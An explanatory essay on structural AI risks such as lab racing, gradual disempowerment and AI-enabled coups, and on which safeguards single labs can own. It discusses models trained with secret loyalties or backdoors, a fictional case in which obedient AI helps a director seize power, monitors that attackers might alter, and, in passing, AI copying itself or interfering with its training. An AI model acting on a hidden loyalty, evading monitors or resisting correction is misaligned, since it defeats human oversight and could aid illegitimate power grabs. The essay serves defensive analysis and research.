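# Recasting structural AI risks as actions individual labs can own

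## What makes an AI risk structural, and what it means for a lab to own a response

A structural AI risk arises from incentives, competition or institutions, and it can cause harm even when every AI system works as designed and nobody wants the harm. Two common examples are a race between companies, in which each tests its models less because its rivals do, and a slow loss of public influence over governments that no longer need their citizens' work or taxes. Labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers, lawmakers and labs have tried to turn pieces of these risks into tasks that one lab can carry out and answer for. It is unclear whether this can be done, in part because of how structural risk is defined.

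### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed the structural category because the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse was incomplete. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video or recording) to disrupt politics.

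Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of a structural risk is nuclear deterrence. Nuclear states deter attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. Suppose AI made it much easier to process surveillance data and track the missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that doesn't want war might then fear losing its arsenal and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. No AI system has to malfunction for this to happen, or even take part in the fighting. They leave open how plausible the scenario is.

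A counterfactual test separates structural risks from misuse and accidents. Removing a malicious person's access would reduce the risk of misuse a good deal, as would making an engineer more careful for the risk of an accident. A structural risk stays at roughly the same level when any one agent changes their behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

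The test is harder to apply to real events. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more and better engineers might have helped. But these pressures were also a cause, and other engineers would have faced them too. "Structural" therefore describes a kind of cause better than it describes a separate class of events.

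Google DeepMind adopted the category but mostly set it aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored after joining the lab, sets out the lab's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural harms as those that come from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm. The plan leaves these harms out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions. It adds only that better alignment techniques would help others address them, since a regulator could then require models to meet a specification.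 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, has a similar third category beside misuse and malfunctions, called "systemic risks", which covers harms from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy.

Read literally, the DeepMind definition rules out any solution by a single lab, because it covers only harms that no change in one actor's behaviour would have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording is a little looser, since a risk that stays roughly the same when one agent acts differently may still fall somewhat. The size of that agent also matters, because a lab that supplies a large part of the world's AI could affect a risk more than a single engineer at Uber could.

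### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the most fully worked-out case of a structural AI risk. They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do, though imperfectly. Part of the answer is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they argue, is that the institutions depend on people in several ways and cannot run without them.

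- Firms need workers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work.
- Governments need soldiers and police. These can refuse orders, and a ruler who badly mistreats the population they come from risks overthrow.
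- Governments also need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and, historically, to grant them a say. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, have less need to listen.
- Ideas and customs need an audience that adopts them and passes them on. A creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with their community, and this has limited how harmful a culture can become.

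AI could do all of these jobs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to more complex ones. An AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work leaves them fewer tasks to move to. It can also staff a security service, generate the profits that a state taxes, and make and consume culture.

Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind a competitor that does not. A defence ministry automates because a rival state is doing so, and a lonely person finds an AI companion more patient than the people around them. None of them is choosing a world in which people have little influence. Millions of decisions together cause that loss, but each contributes too little to give the person making it much reason to choose differently.

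As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to give people what they want, and people have less to bargain with. Where incentives already reward harm, AI may follow them more effectively than people did. People's loss of influence also spreads from one institution to the next, because a company that grows rich from automation can spend its money on shaping law and public opinion. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state for their living at the same time as it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are well off but have less and less influence, from a severe one, in which they cannot afford land, energy and other basics because AI systems outbid them. They think the severe outcome could end in human extinction.

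In this argument, the drift can continue even if every AI system does exactly what its local instructions require, so aligning each model with its developer's intentions is not enough to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

A long literature in political history supports the claim that institutions have served people partly because those institutions needed them. The rest of the argument depends on a forecast that AI will replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would leave people in their jobs and so preserve most of their leverage.

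The example of the oil states is also disputed. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, an online post about how people use terms in this area, pointed out that Norway was a rich democracy when it found oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. The commenter admitted that this is a single case, and that oil made up a far smaller share of Norway's economy than AI might reach. Norway is a fair test of what happens when a state can live on something other than its citizens' taxes, but it still needed Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers, so it hardly tests what happens when a state stops depending on its citizens in every way at once.

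Other forces may push the opposite way. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that many competing companies could put equally capable AI into many hands, and that AI might make direct democracy easier. The gradual disempowerment argument identifies a mechanism but does not estimate its speed or probability, and measurement has barely begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in individual conversations with AI models and treats societal disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive.

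### Intent and speed

Discussions of these risks often conflate whether anyone is trying to bring the outcome about (deliberate or emergent) with how fast it arrives (sudden or gradual). Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with an abrupt takeover by AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, had earlier contrasted "decisive" risks, which strike in one overwhelming event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller social harms build up until they cross a threshold. Both contrasts are mainly about speed. Shah and colleagues go further and include slowness in their account of structural risk, writing that its causes extend over a long enough period that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them.

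The post on sense-making argues that intent matters more than speed. Its test is whether one should picture some actor consciously trying to concentrate power. A cabal of politicians could follow a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, which would be slow but deliberate. Or competing companies could release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it. Within months, most people might lose the ability to judge their own interests, though nobody had planned it. The post's author accepts that most real cases would be mixtures.

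| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A coup by a small group that controls automated military forces | A ten-year plan to dismantle elections and courts |
| Emergent | A race between labs that ends in catastrophe within a year or two | Gradual disempowerment |

AI-enabled coups, in which AI does work that would otherwise need many cooperating people, belong in the deliberate row. They look like misuse by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since there is a culprit to stop. Their background is structural, though, because an army that needs fewer willing soldiers is easier for any plotter to use, and 80,000 Hours notes that competition between great powers might rush the automation of armies. A coup can also follow from a lead in AI. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe how a company or country can build up such a lead gradually, gain it rapidly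 if its AI starts improving itself, or acquire it instantly by hacking or seizing someone else's systems.

Writers disagree about which row the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits belong in. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the existing literature, about 35 percent of source documents present them as intentional, 33 percent present them as unintentional, and 31 percent either present them as neither or leave the matter unclear. Intent matters because a lab can refuse to help someone who intends the harm, but there may be no such person when the risk is emergent.

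Racing between labs is emergent in this sense, although every lab speeds up on purpose. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models two incentives to race. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance at the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' stakes. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It predicts that three racing labs would get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

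These numbers are illustrations. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and tuned the model so that racing labs would go that fast. Only the gap between the two figures is a result, and it depends on the other assumptions. The more useful finding is that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule bound every lab. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. Its participants took their opponent's last move into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A stylised game is very different from decision-making in a real lab, but the result suggests that a player's position in a race affects how much risk they take, whatever their general appetite for risk.

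### Recasting a risk as a task

Recasting a structural risk means restating it as an owned action, which is a measure that a named actor is responsible for and can carry out alone, and that others can verify. In the case of the Uber crash, "Keep the emergency brake on during road tests" would have been an owned action, because Uber could have done this alone and an inspector could have checked it on any car. "Reduce the competitive pressure on self-driving units" would not qualify, because no particular actor is responsible for it.

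Recasting a structural risk as an owned action leaves a residual risk, which is the part of the original risk that remains when the actor carries out the action perfectly and nobody else changes anything. Even with the brake back on, the engineers would still have had a chief executive to impress and competitors to match, and they might have compromised safety in some other way.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe doubted that acting alone could deal with many of the significant risks. They thought effective norms need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish whoever crosses them. A lab can start on the first three by defining a problem, drawing a line for its own conduct and letting outsiders monitor it, but it cannot punish its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that the more value a limit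 on AI's influence sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also warn that if only some countries adopt such a limit, people in the most powerful economies may end up with the least say.

Four questions help in judging any particular owned action.

1. Who acts? The answer should name a lab, and ideally an office inside it, with the power to do the thing without waiting for anyone else.
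2. How can anyone check? It is usually easier to verify that a lab did what it promised than to show that doing so lowered the risk, and evidence of compliance can pass for evidence of safety.
3. What happens if other labs do not follow? A customer whom one lab refuses may simply go to another. This is substitution, and it can cancel the effect of a refusal that the lab itself carried out faithfully.
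4. What risk remains if the action succeeds completely? This is the residual risk, and it can be large even when the lab has done everything it said it would.

How much a lab owes when the outcome depends on all of them is a further matter, for theories of shared responsibility.

Banking is a convenient test case because a run on all banks is a structural risk that most people already understand. Suppose a bank has 100 in assets, with 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and owes depositors 92. The remaining 8 is capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank decides to raise its capital to 15 and rely on only 85 in deposits.

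The actor is clear, since the bank's board can decide this and its shareholders can put up the money. Auditors and supervisors can check the ratio fairly easily from the balance sheet, provided the loans are worth what the bank says. But if other banks keep their capital at 8 percent, their owners earn more on each unit they invest. Those banks can lend at slightly lower rates, so some borrowers will move to them, and the weaker banks will then hold more of the country's loans.

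Now suppose that depositors everywhere panic, and this bank's customers ask for 40. It pays out its 10 in cash and must raise the other 30 by selling loans. On an ordinary day other banks would buy them at close to full value, but today every bank is selling. If loans sell for three-quarters of face value, the bank has to sell 40 of them to raise 30. It loses 10 and survives, where a bank with 8 in capital would have failed. If they sell for 60 percent, it has to sell 50, loses 20, and fails too. The extra capital helped up to a point, and the bank did everything it had undertaken to do. It failed because loan prices were so low when all the other banks were selling, and only someone who can act for the whole system, such as a central bank that lends against sound loans, can do much about that.

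## Lab safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Unlike a bank run, a coup has plotters, and soldiers and officials have often obstructed them by refusing to take part. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what would happen once AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and what labs and governments could do before then. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. In April 2025, they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

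### Three risk factors

A general fear that AI will concentrate power gives a lab no specific action to take. Forethought breaks that fear into three risk factors, each of which points to something a lab or government could look for.

An AI workforce could answer to a single leader. AI staff trained simply to obey would neither refuse an order nor leak it. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, a lab trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. The AI will then carry out an order to tamper with the next model, as long as no law forbids it. In another example, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. Labs have already handed much of their own work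 to AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that agents write over 90 percent of the code Anthropic adopts, although senior staff still make the most consequential decisions.

An AI could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that someone has deliberately trained it to serve a particular person or group and hidden this from its users. Forethought considers lab executives the most likely culprits, especially once they have replaced their employees with obedient AI. One compromised model can help train the next, so a loyalty planted in a lab's internal research model could reach the models that an army buys years later.

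Lastly, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave only a few labs able to compete, and one may pull far ahead once its AI speeds up the lab's research. Access may also narrow inside each lab. Employees could lose access to the strongest models as these grow more dangerous and as AI takes over the research, while the chief executive keeps access. An executive could even demand an unmonitored version, arguing that monitoring slows work or creates legal risk.

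Forethought describes four routes from these factors to a coup by military AI: a flawed chain of command, secret loyalties in weapons systems, hacking of those systems, and a private force built quickly and in secret. A plotter would need only part of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. AI could also help with traditional coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and with the slower removal of checks on a head of state.

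### One path from start to finish

One of Forethought's invented cases involves all three factors. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The project develops an AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so he can give orders instead of working with dozens of teams. When he begins to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise the technology, he consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it recommends making every future system secretly loyal to him.

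His AI workforce does so, and each generation of models passes the loyalty on to the next. The systems go through rigorous security tests, but the tests find nothing because no outside organisation has AI as capable as the project's. Soon the military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that all obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. Military leaders cannot override the order, and he declares himself head of state.

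Reeves needed obedient AI staff before he could plant a secret loyalty unnoticed, and he needed exclusive access so that nobody else could find it. Early in the process, a few remaining human researchers, or a rule requiring a second person to approve changes to training, could have obstructed him with little effort. Once the robots were in service, stopping him would have taken another army. He also did not start out planning to seize the country.

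The story shows a limit on what labs can do, though it doesn't indicate how likely any of this is. The government merged the labs, and its military came to depend on AI from one project. By the time Reeves turned against the president, no independent frontier lab was left to refuse his requests or check his models.

### What the measures are meant to do

Forethought proposes usage rules, backed by logging and review, to guard against a workforce that answers to one leader. Labs would write the rules into their model specifications and into contracts with governments. Training a model to refuse is not enough, because each request in a coup attempt may look harmless. For example, lobbying is legal, and engineers have to find security flaws before they can fix them. So the lab would also record what people ask its AI to do, and reviewers would later compare patterns of activity with each person's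 official duties.

AI research is hard to safeguard because a plotter's request could look much like a legitimate one. For example, a safety researcher may train a model with a hidden loyalty to see whether auditors can find it. Banning all such requests would block the safety research too. Forethought suggests that labs could allow this work and check the records afterwards, or train their models to refuse until several people have signed off. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more signatures.

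Labs can guard against secret loyalties with audits and separation of duties. Auditors search for hidden objectives in a model that appears to behave well. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. It prefers outside auditors, but if a lab will not open everything to outsiders, an internal team could do the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one. Separation of duties makes a loyalty harder to plant because different teams of people control different stages of development, even after AI could run all of them, and several people review all the code. A lab can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, keep copies of it in several places, and check later that the model still matches. This would expose tampering after training, but not a loyalty trained in from the start.

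Labs could reduce the risk from exclusive access by requiring multi-party approval and sharing access more widely. Some employees can use versions of their lab's models that have few safety limits, and a coup plotter would want one of these. A lab could require several people's permission for each use, route all use through a monitored interface, or avoid making such models at all.

Sharing is more complicated because it could make a capability less useful for a coup but also make it available to terrorists. Forethought would therefore have labs make strategic and general office skills public where possible and offer hacking skills first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to the best AI-research skills. Few people would have access to military skills, which several government bodies would oversee.

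Forethought also wants a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to try to obtain an unrestricted model and plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. This would test whether the other measures work in combination. Forethought supports those measures with arguments but gives no trial results, and it concedes that rules strict enough to prevent a coup might greatly reduce productivity.

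### Who could carry out the eight rules

Forethought lists eight candidate rules and the coup path that each would block. Here they are sorted by who could put them into effect.

| Who could act | Rule | Path it would block |
|---|---|---|
| A lab alone | AI systems follow the law | All paths |
| A lab alone | AI systems refuse to help anyone get round the lab's security or plant a secret loyalty, and the lab logs and reviews internal use | Secret loyalties in military AI |
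| A lab alone | The lab shares general intellectual and strategic capabilities widely | All paths |
| A lab and a government, by contract | Defenders use powerful hacking capabilities to secure critical systems before wide release | Hacking of military AI |
| A lab and a government, by contract | Weapons development with AI has substantial government oversight | A rapid, secret military build-up |
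| A lab and a government, by contract | Government AI does not serve partisan interests | Conventional coups and the erosion of checks |
| A government alone | No individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup | A flawed chain of command |
| A government alone | The military uses AI from several independent projects | Secret loyalties in military AI |

Some of these placements are debatable. A lab can refuse to do unsupervised weapons research, but it cannot appoint the legislature's supervisors. It can secure its own computers without a contract, but not the army's. It could put the ban on partisan use in its terms of service, but it might see little of what a government does with the model afterwards.

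The rule that AI should follow the law is the easiest for a lab to adopt, but it may be the hardest to apply because rival authorities in a constitutional crisis can each claim to have the law on their side. Some steps that would help a coup may also be legal, including inserting a secret loyalty into an AI, so secret loyalties need their own prohibition.

The three rules that a lab can carry out itself mostly guard against people inside the lab. The two that only a government can carry out both concern the army, which would supply the force for most of these coups. Even if a lab followed its three rules perfectly, a head of state could still take personal command of robots that ran on another company's models.

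### What labs have adopted

Anthropic has published plans for one of these measures, logging and review. They appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that sets out the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The relevant entry covers AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expects.

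Anthropic says it plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, in which it collects logs of all critical development activities in one place and uses AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from its published constitution. Searching for such departures might reveal an attempt to plant a secret loyalty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets on which it will grade its progress, rather than hard commitments.

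Anthropic proposes limits on senior leaders only in its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to on its own. Under these recommendations, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the most access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, along with compartmentalization, controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

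It gives a general reason for keeping the two lists apart. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. That reason applies better to a pause than to controls on a chief executive. Internal controls would slow a company somewhat, and Forethought expects some of them to create legal risk, but a company can restrict its own leaders without waiting for a competitor to do the same. These controls are among the easier items on the industry list to turn into actions an individual lab can own.

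Anthropic's earlier plans for security had a similar gap. The public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to make access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) temporary and to require a stated reason and approval from more than one person. In May 2025, however, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, had to withstand. It reasoned that the weapons threats behind the standard involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, so a few employees who might steal one made little difference. That reasoning may not apply to a coup, which might need only one well-placed employee.

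Labs also need people to review their logs. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They infer from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' sessions are sent for review. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving AI, though the same records might reveal a person who gave improper orders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan sets structural risks aside, so much of Forethought's advice on spreading authority between labs and governments seems to fall outside it.

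### Voting control at Anthropic

Forethought advises labs to distribute authority internally, for example through strong, independent boards, and to let employees keep their influence even once AI could replace them. For comparison, Anthropic would have five classes of common stock under its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, with only one class for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single share of another class would carry 50.1 percent of the votes. That share would belong to a company whose members are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

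These votes apply to general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic must also consult this trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the board approves any change to the scaling policy. On paper, then, the chief executive answers to a board that he and his co-founders mostly do not choose. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

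A majority of votes does not in itself give access to the models, and seven people can restrain one another, a check that a single person would lack. The arrangement also gives employees some weight, as Forethought recommends, though in Mowshowitz's reading they would use it on the founders' side. It protects fairly well against outside investors who might want to strip away safeguards for profit. It protects less well against the founders themselves, and Forethought worries most about people in their position. Stopping them would require the trust and board to be willing to oppose them and the employees to let that happen.

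### Research on secret loyalties

An AI's secret loyalty is designed to be hidden from outsiders, unlike a share structure, which they can read in a public filing. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that technical researchers should treat these loyalties as a distinct problem. Public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with a loyalty that a lab declares openly, for instance in a model specification, but they can do little about an undisclosed one.

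The summary of *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes two ways in which these loyalties vary. One is how often the loyalty is active. A model might favour its principal, the person or group it serves, only after a particular signal, or look for opportunities in every conversation. The other is how much the model decides for itself, from taking a single fixed action to doing whatever would help the principal most. Researchers have built simple versions in small models, but it is an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds. Current audits cannot reliably find a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden.

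The paper also mentions a case from a model in public use. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows what a secret loyalty might look like from outside, though it was not one by the paper's definition, which requires intent.

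The paper's optimism comes from the fact that a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. Testers can draw up a list of plausible ones and check whether a model treats any of them differently from comparable people or organisations. General misalignment offers no such list. The authors propose five directions for research:

- Build research models with known, artificial loyalties of many kinds, so that others can study them. One of the authors suggests publishing the studies without describing how anyone made the models.
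- Test existing detection and repair methods on those models.
- Find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical.
- Protect the monitoring tools, because an attacker who can alter a model may be able to alter its monitor too.
- Learn to detect a loyalty in a finished model, and to remove it without knowing what activates it.

They also advise labs to restrict everyone's access to the training process, including that of executives. Anthropic recommends a similar control to the industry but does not promise to adopt it itself.

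Labs may underinvest in these safeguards if left to themselves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares protection against hidden tampering with protection against outages. An outage immediately costs a company revenue, which gives it a financial reason to prevent one. Tampering would also damage a lab's reputation if it came to light, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead labs to fund the research. The paper proposes four layers of defence: secure infrastructure, checks on training data, audits of the finished model, and controls that limit the damage from any compromised model that gets through. Some of the help it calls for could only come from a government, such as having intelligence agencies test a lab's systems by attacking them and then share what they know about real threats.

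The danger may be less immediate than it seems. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that existing models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, though they expected this might change soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that secret loyalty may be hard to train reliably, because models often learn something other than what their trainers intended. A plotter would need the model to hide its loyalty for years and then act correctly in a new situation, and an early mistake could expose the plot. These difficulties give defenders some time, but they are a weak safeguard because better training methods would also help the plotter.

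### Whether leaders can remove safeguards that bind them

Many of these measures restrict the people who run the lab, who may be able to cancel them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that safeguards can still help because an attempt to seize power may be opportunistic, removing safeguards has drawbacks for the leader, and other people may resist.

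Many people who would take power if given the chance might never plot to get it. If nobody ends up in a position where a coup is easy, most attempts may never begin. Reeves, for example, thought of secret loyalties only after he had an obedient workforce and a private adviser. Forethought has no figures on how many potential plotters are like him, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect them. A leader may also drop safeguards for ordinary reasons, such as speed, and notice only later what has become possible. This is a reason to watch for every removal of a safeguard, including those that look innocent.

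One argument for these safeguards is that some are hard for one person to undo. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, although it can look for another supplier. An executive will struggle to justify scrapping a security measure that barely slows anyone down. Anthropic's procedures partly support this argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, propose changes to it. The board must approve them, and the company publishes each new version with a record of what changed. Deleting a commitment from the policy would therefore attract attention, but exempting one account from logging might not, unless someone else had to approve the exemption. Anthropic requires that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer reach a board member, but the policy has no equivalent rule for complaints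 about the chief executive.

Legislators, board members, employees and rival companies may also resist, because they all stand to lose from a coup. Even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits on whoever could attempt one, since nobody yet knows who that will be. That reasoning will persuade fewer of them once it is clear who is ahead. Employees could also lose leverage, because a lab that can run without its staff has less to fear if they resign. The automation that makes a coup possible also removes some of the people who would defend the safeguards, so safeguards are most likely to last if a lab adopts them while it still needs its employees.

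### How much of the risk was structural

Much of the risk of AI-enabled coups is misuse, so there is someone to stop, which helps explain why Forethought could turn it into so many specific tasks. The structural part consists of the background conditions that bring a plotter close to success. Rivalry pushes armies to automate quickly, the cost of training limits the frontier to a few labs, and leaders of all kinds like staff who do not refuse orders. One lab's access controls do not change these conditions.

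Insiders and customers also differ in how easily they can turn to another lab. A chief executive who cannot corrupt the models at one lab has no easy way to corrupt a competitor's, so internal controls that work remove most of the danger from a lab's own executives, whatever other labs do. But a head of state who wants obedient AI can approach every lab and needs only one to agree. The remaining risk therefore includes plots at labs without such controls and most of the danger from governments.

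Forethought's most structural recommendation is to avoid merging AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary. Labs of similar ability can check one another's models, and a military can buy from more than one of them. But they also race one another, and Forethought acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing and make it easier to invest in safety and protect models from foreign theft. The best number of labs for preventing a coup may be too high to prevent a race, and no lab can choose that number alone.

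## Model specifications that forbid help with power grabs

Past power grabs needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI could do their work instead. One response is to train the AI to refuse where a person might have. A lab can require this in its model specification, the document in which it states how its models should behave.

The number of people a plot needed mattered because any of them might refuse or expose it. As a rough calculation, suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, their shared training means that if one accepts the order, the others probably will too, so the plotter's chance could be as high as 95 percent. Real people are less independent than the calculation assumes, since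 soldiers watch one another and many join a coup once it looks likely to win. But shared training can also help the defenders. If a lab trains a model to refuse reliably, every copy will refuse, whereas no army can count on all its soldiers to do the same.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. It promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, for manipulation or exclusion at scale, or for eroding participation in civic processes. These promises appear in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but none of the changes it describes there concerns power.

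The Spec's direct instructions to the model are narrower. Among other things, the model must not help with illicit activity, aid violent extremists or write political messages aimed at manipulating particular people or groups. It may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Someone planning a violent coup would eventually ask for something these rules forbid, but someone gathering power by lawful means might not.

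OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then users' requests. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a root rule within a conversation. The model should still follow the root rules even if a system message announces a testing mode in which no safety policy applies. An executive who typed an improper order into a deployed model would therefore get the same refusal as a customer, and would have to change the Spec or use a different model.

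OpenAI also forbids its models to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. A model that recognised a plot could refuse to do its part but, unlike a soldier or an official, it could not warn anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI relies instead on automated monitoring and human review, and it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

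In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee refusing to break antitrust law.

In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution but was speaking for himself, described this provision as an attempt by Anthropic to constrain itself. Claude may protest and withhold its labour, which he likened to a boycott, but it may not resist in other ways, such as copying itself elsewhere or interfering with its training. It should also accept a legitimate decision by Anthropic to shut it down. Carlsmith noted that a boycott becomes more powerful as AI does a larger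 share of the work. If AI did all the work at an institution, it might be able to shut the institution down by refusing.

If Claude refuses an order but accepts shutdown, Anthropic could train a successor that complies. Claude's duty to cooperate covers only legitimate decisions, so the meaning of "legitimate" matters a good deal. Carlsmith argued that a constitution does not need an exact boundary for words like this, because models already understand them roughly as people do and an author who is unsure of the boundary can concentrate on flagrant cases. That may work for an order to help cancel an election, but it helps less in a constitutional crisis, and Carlsmith himself said that people still need to debate how AI should behave in one.

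The two labs disagree about how much a model should judge for itself. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. It prefers a small set of fixed rules, with wide freedom for users within them. Anthropic relies more on judgement because, in Carlsmith's account, attempts to turn moral common sense into rules often lose much of it. Fixed rules are easier to check but may not cover a method of taking power that nobody foresaw. A model using its own judgement might recognise such a method, but outsiders cannot easily predict what the model will do from reading its specification.

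### From a written rule to a refusal

A written rule has no effect until a model is trained to follow it. At Anthropic, Claude does much of that work by producing training data, with the constitution as guidance. Carlsmith said that, in practice, a word such as "ethical" means whatever Claude takes it to mean when generating that data. The same must be true of "illegitimate". If the current model slightly misunderstands legitimate power, it could pass that mistake on to the next model.

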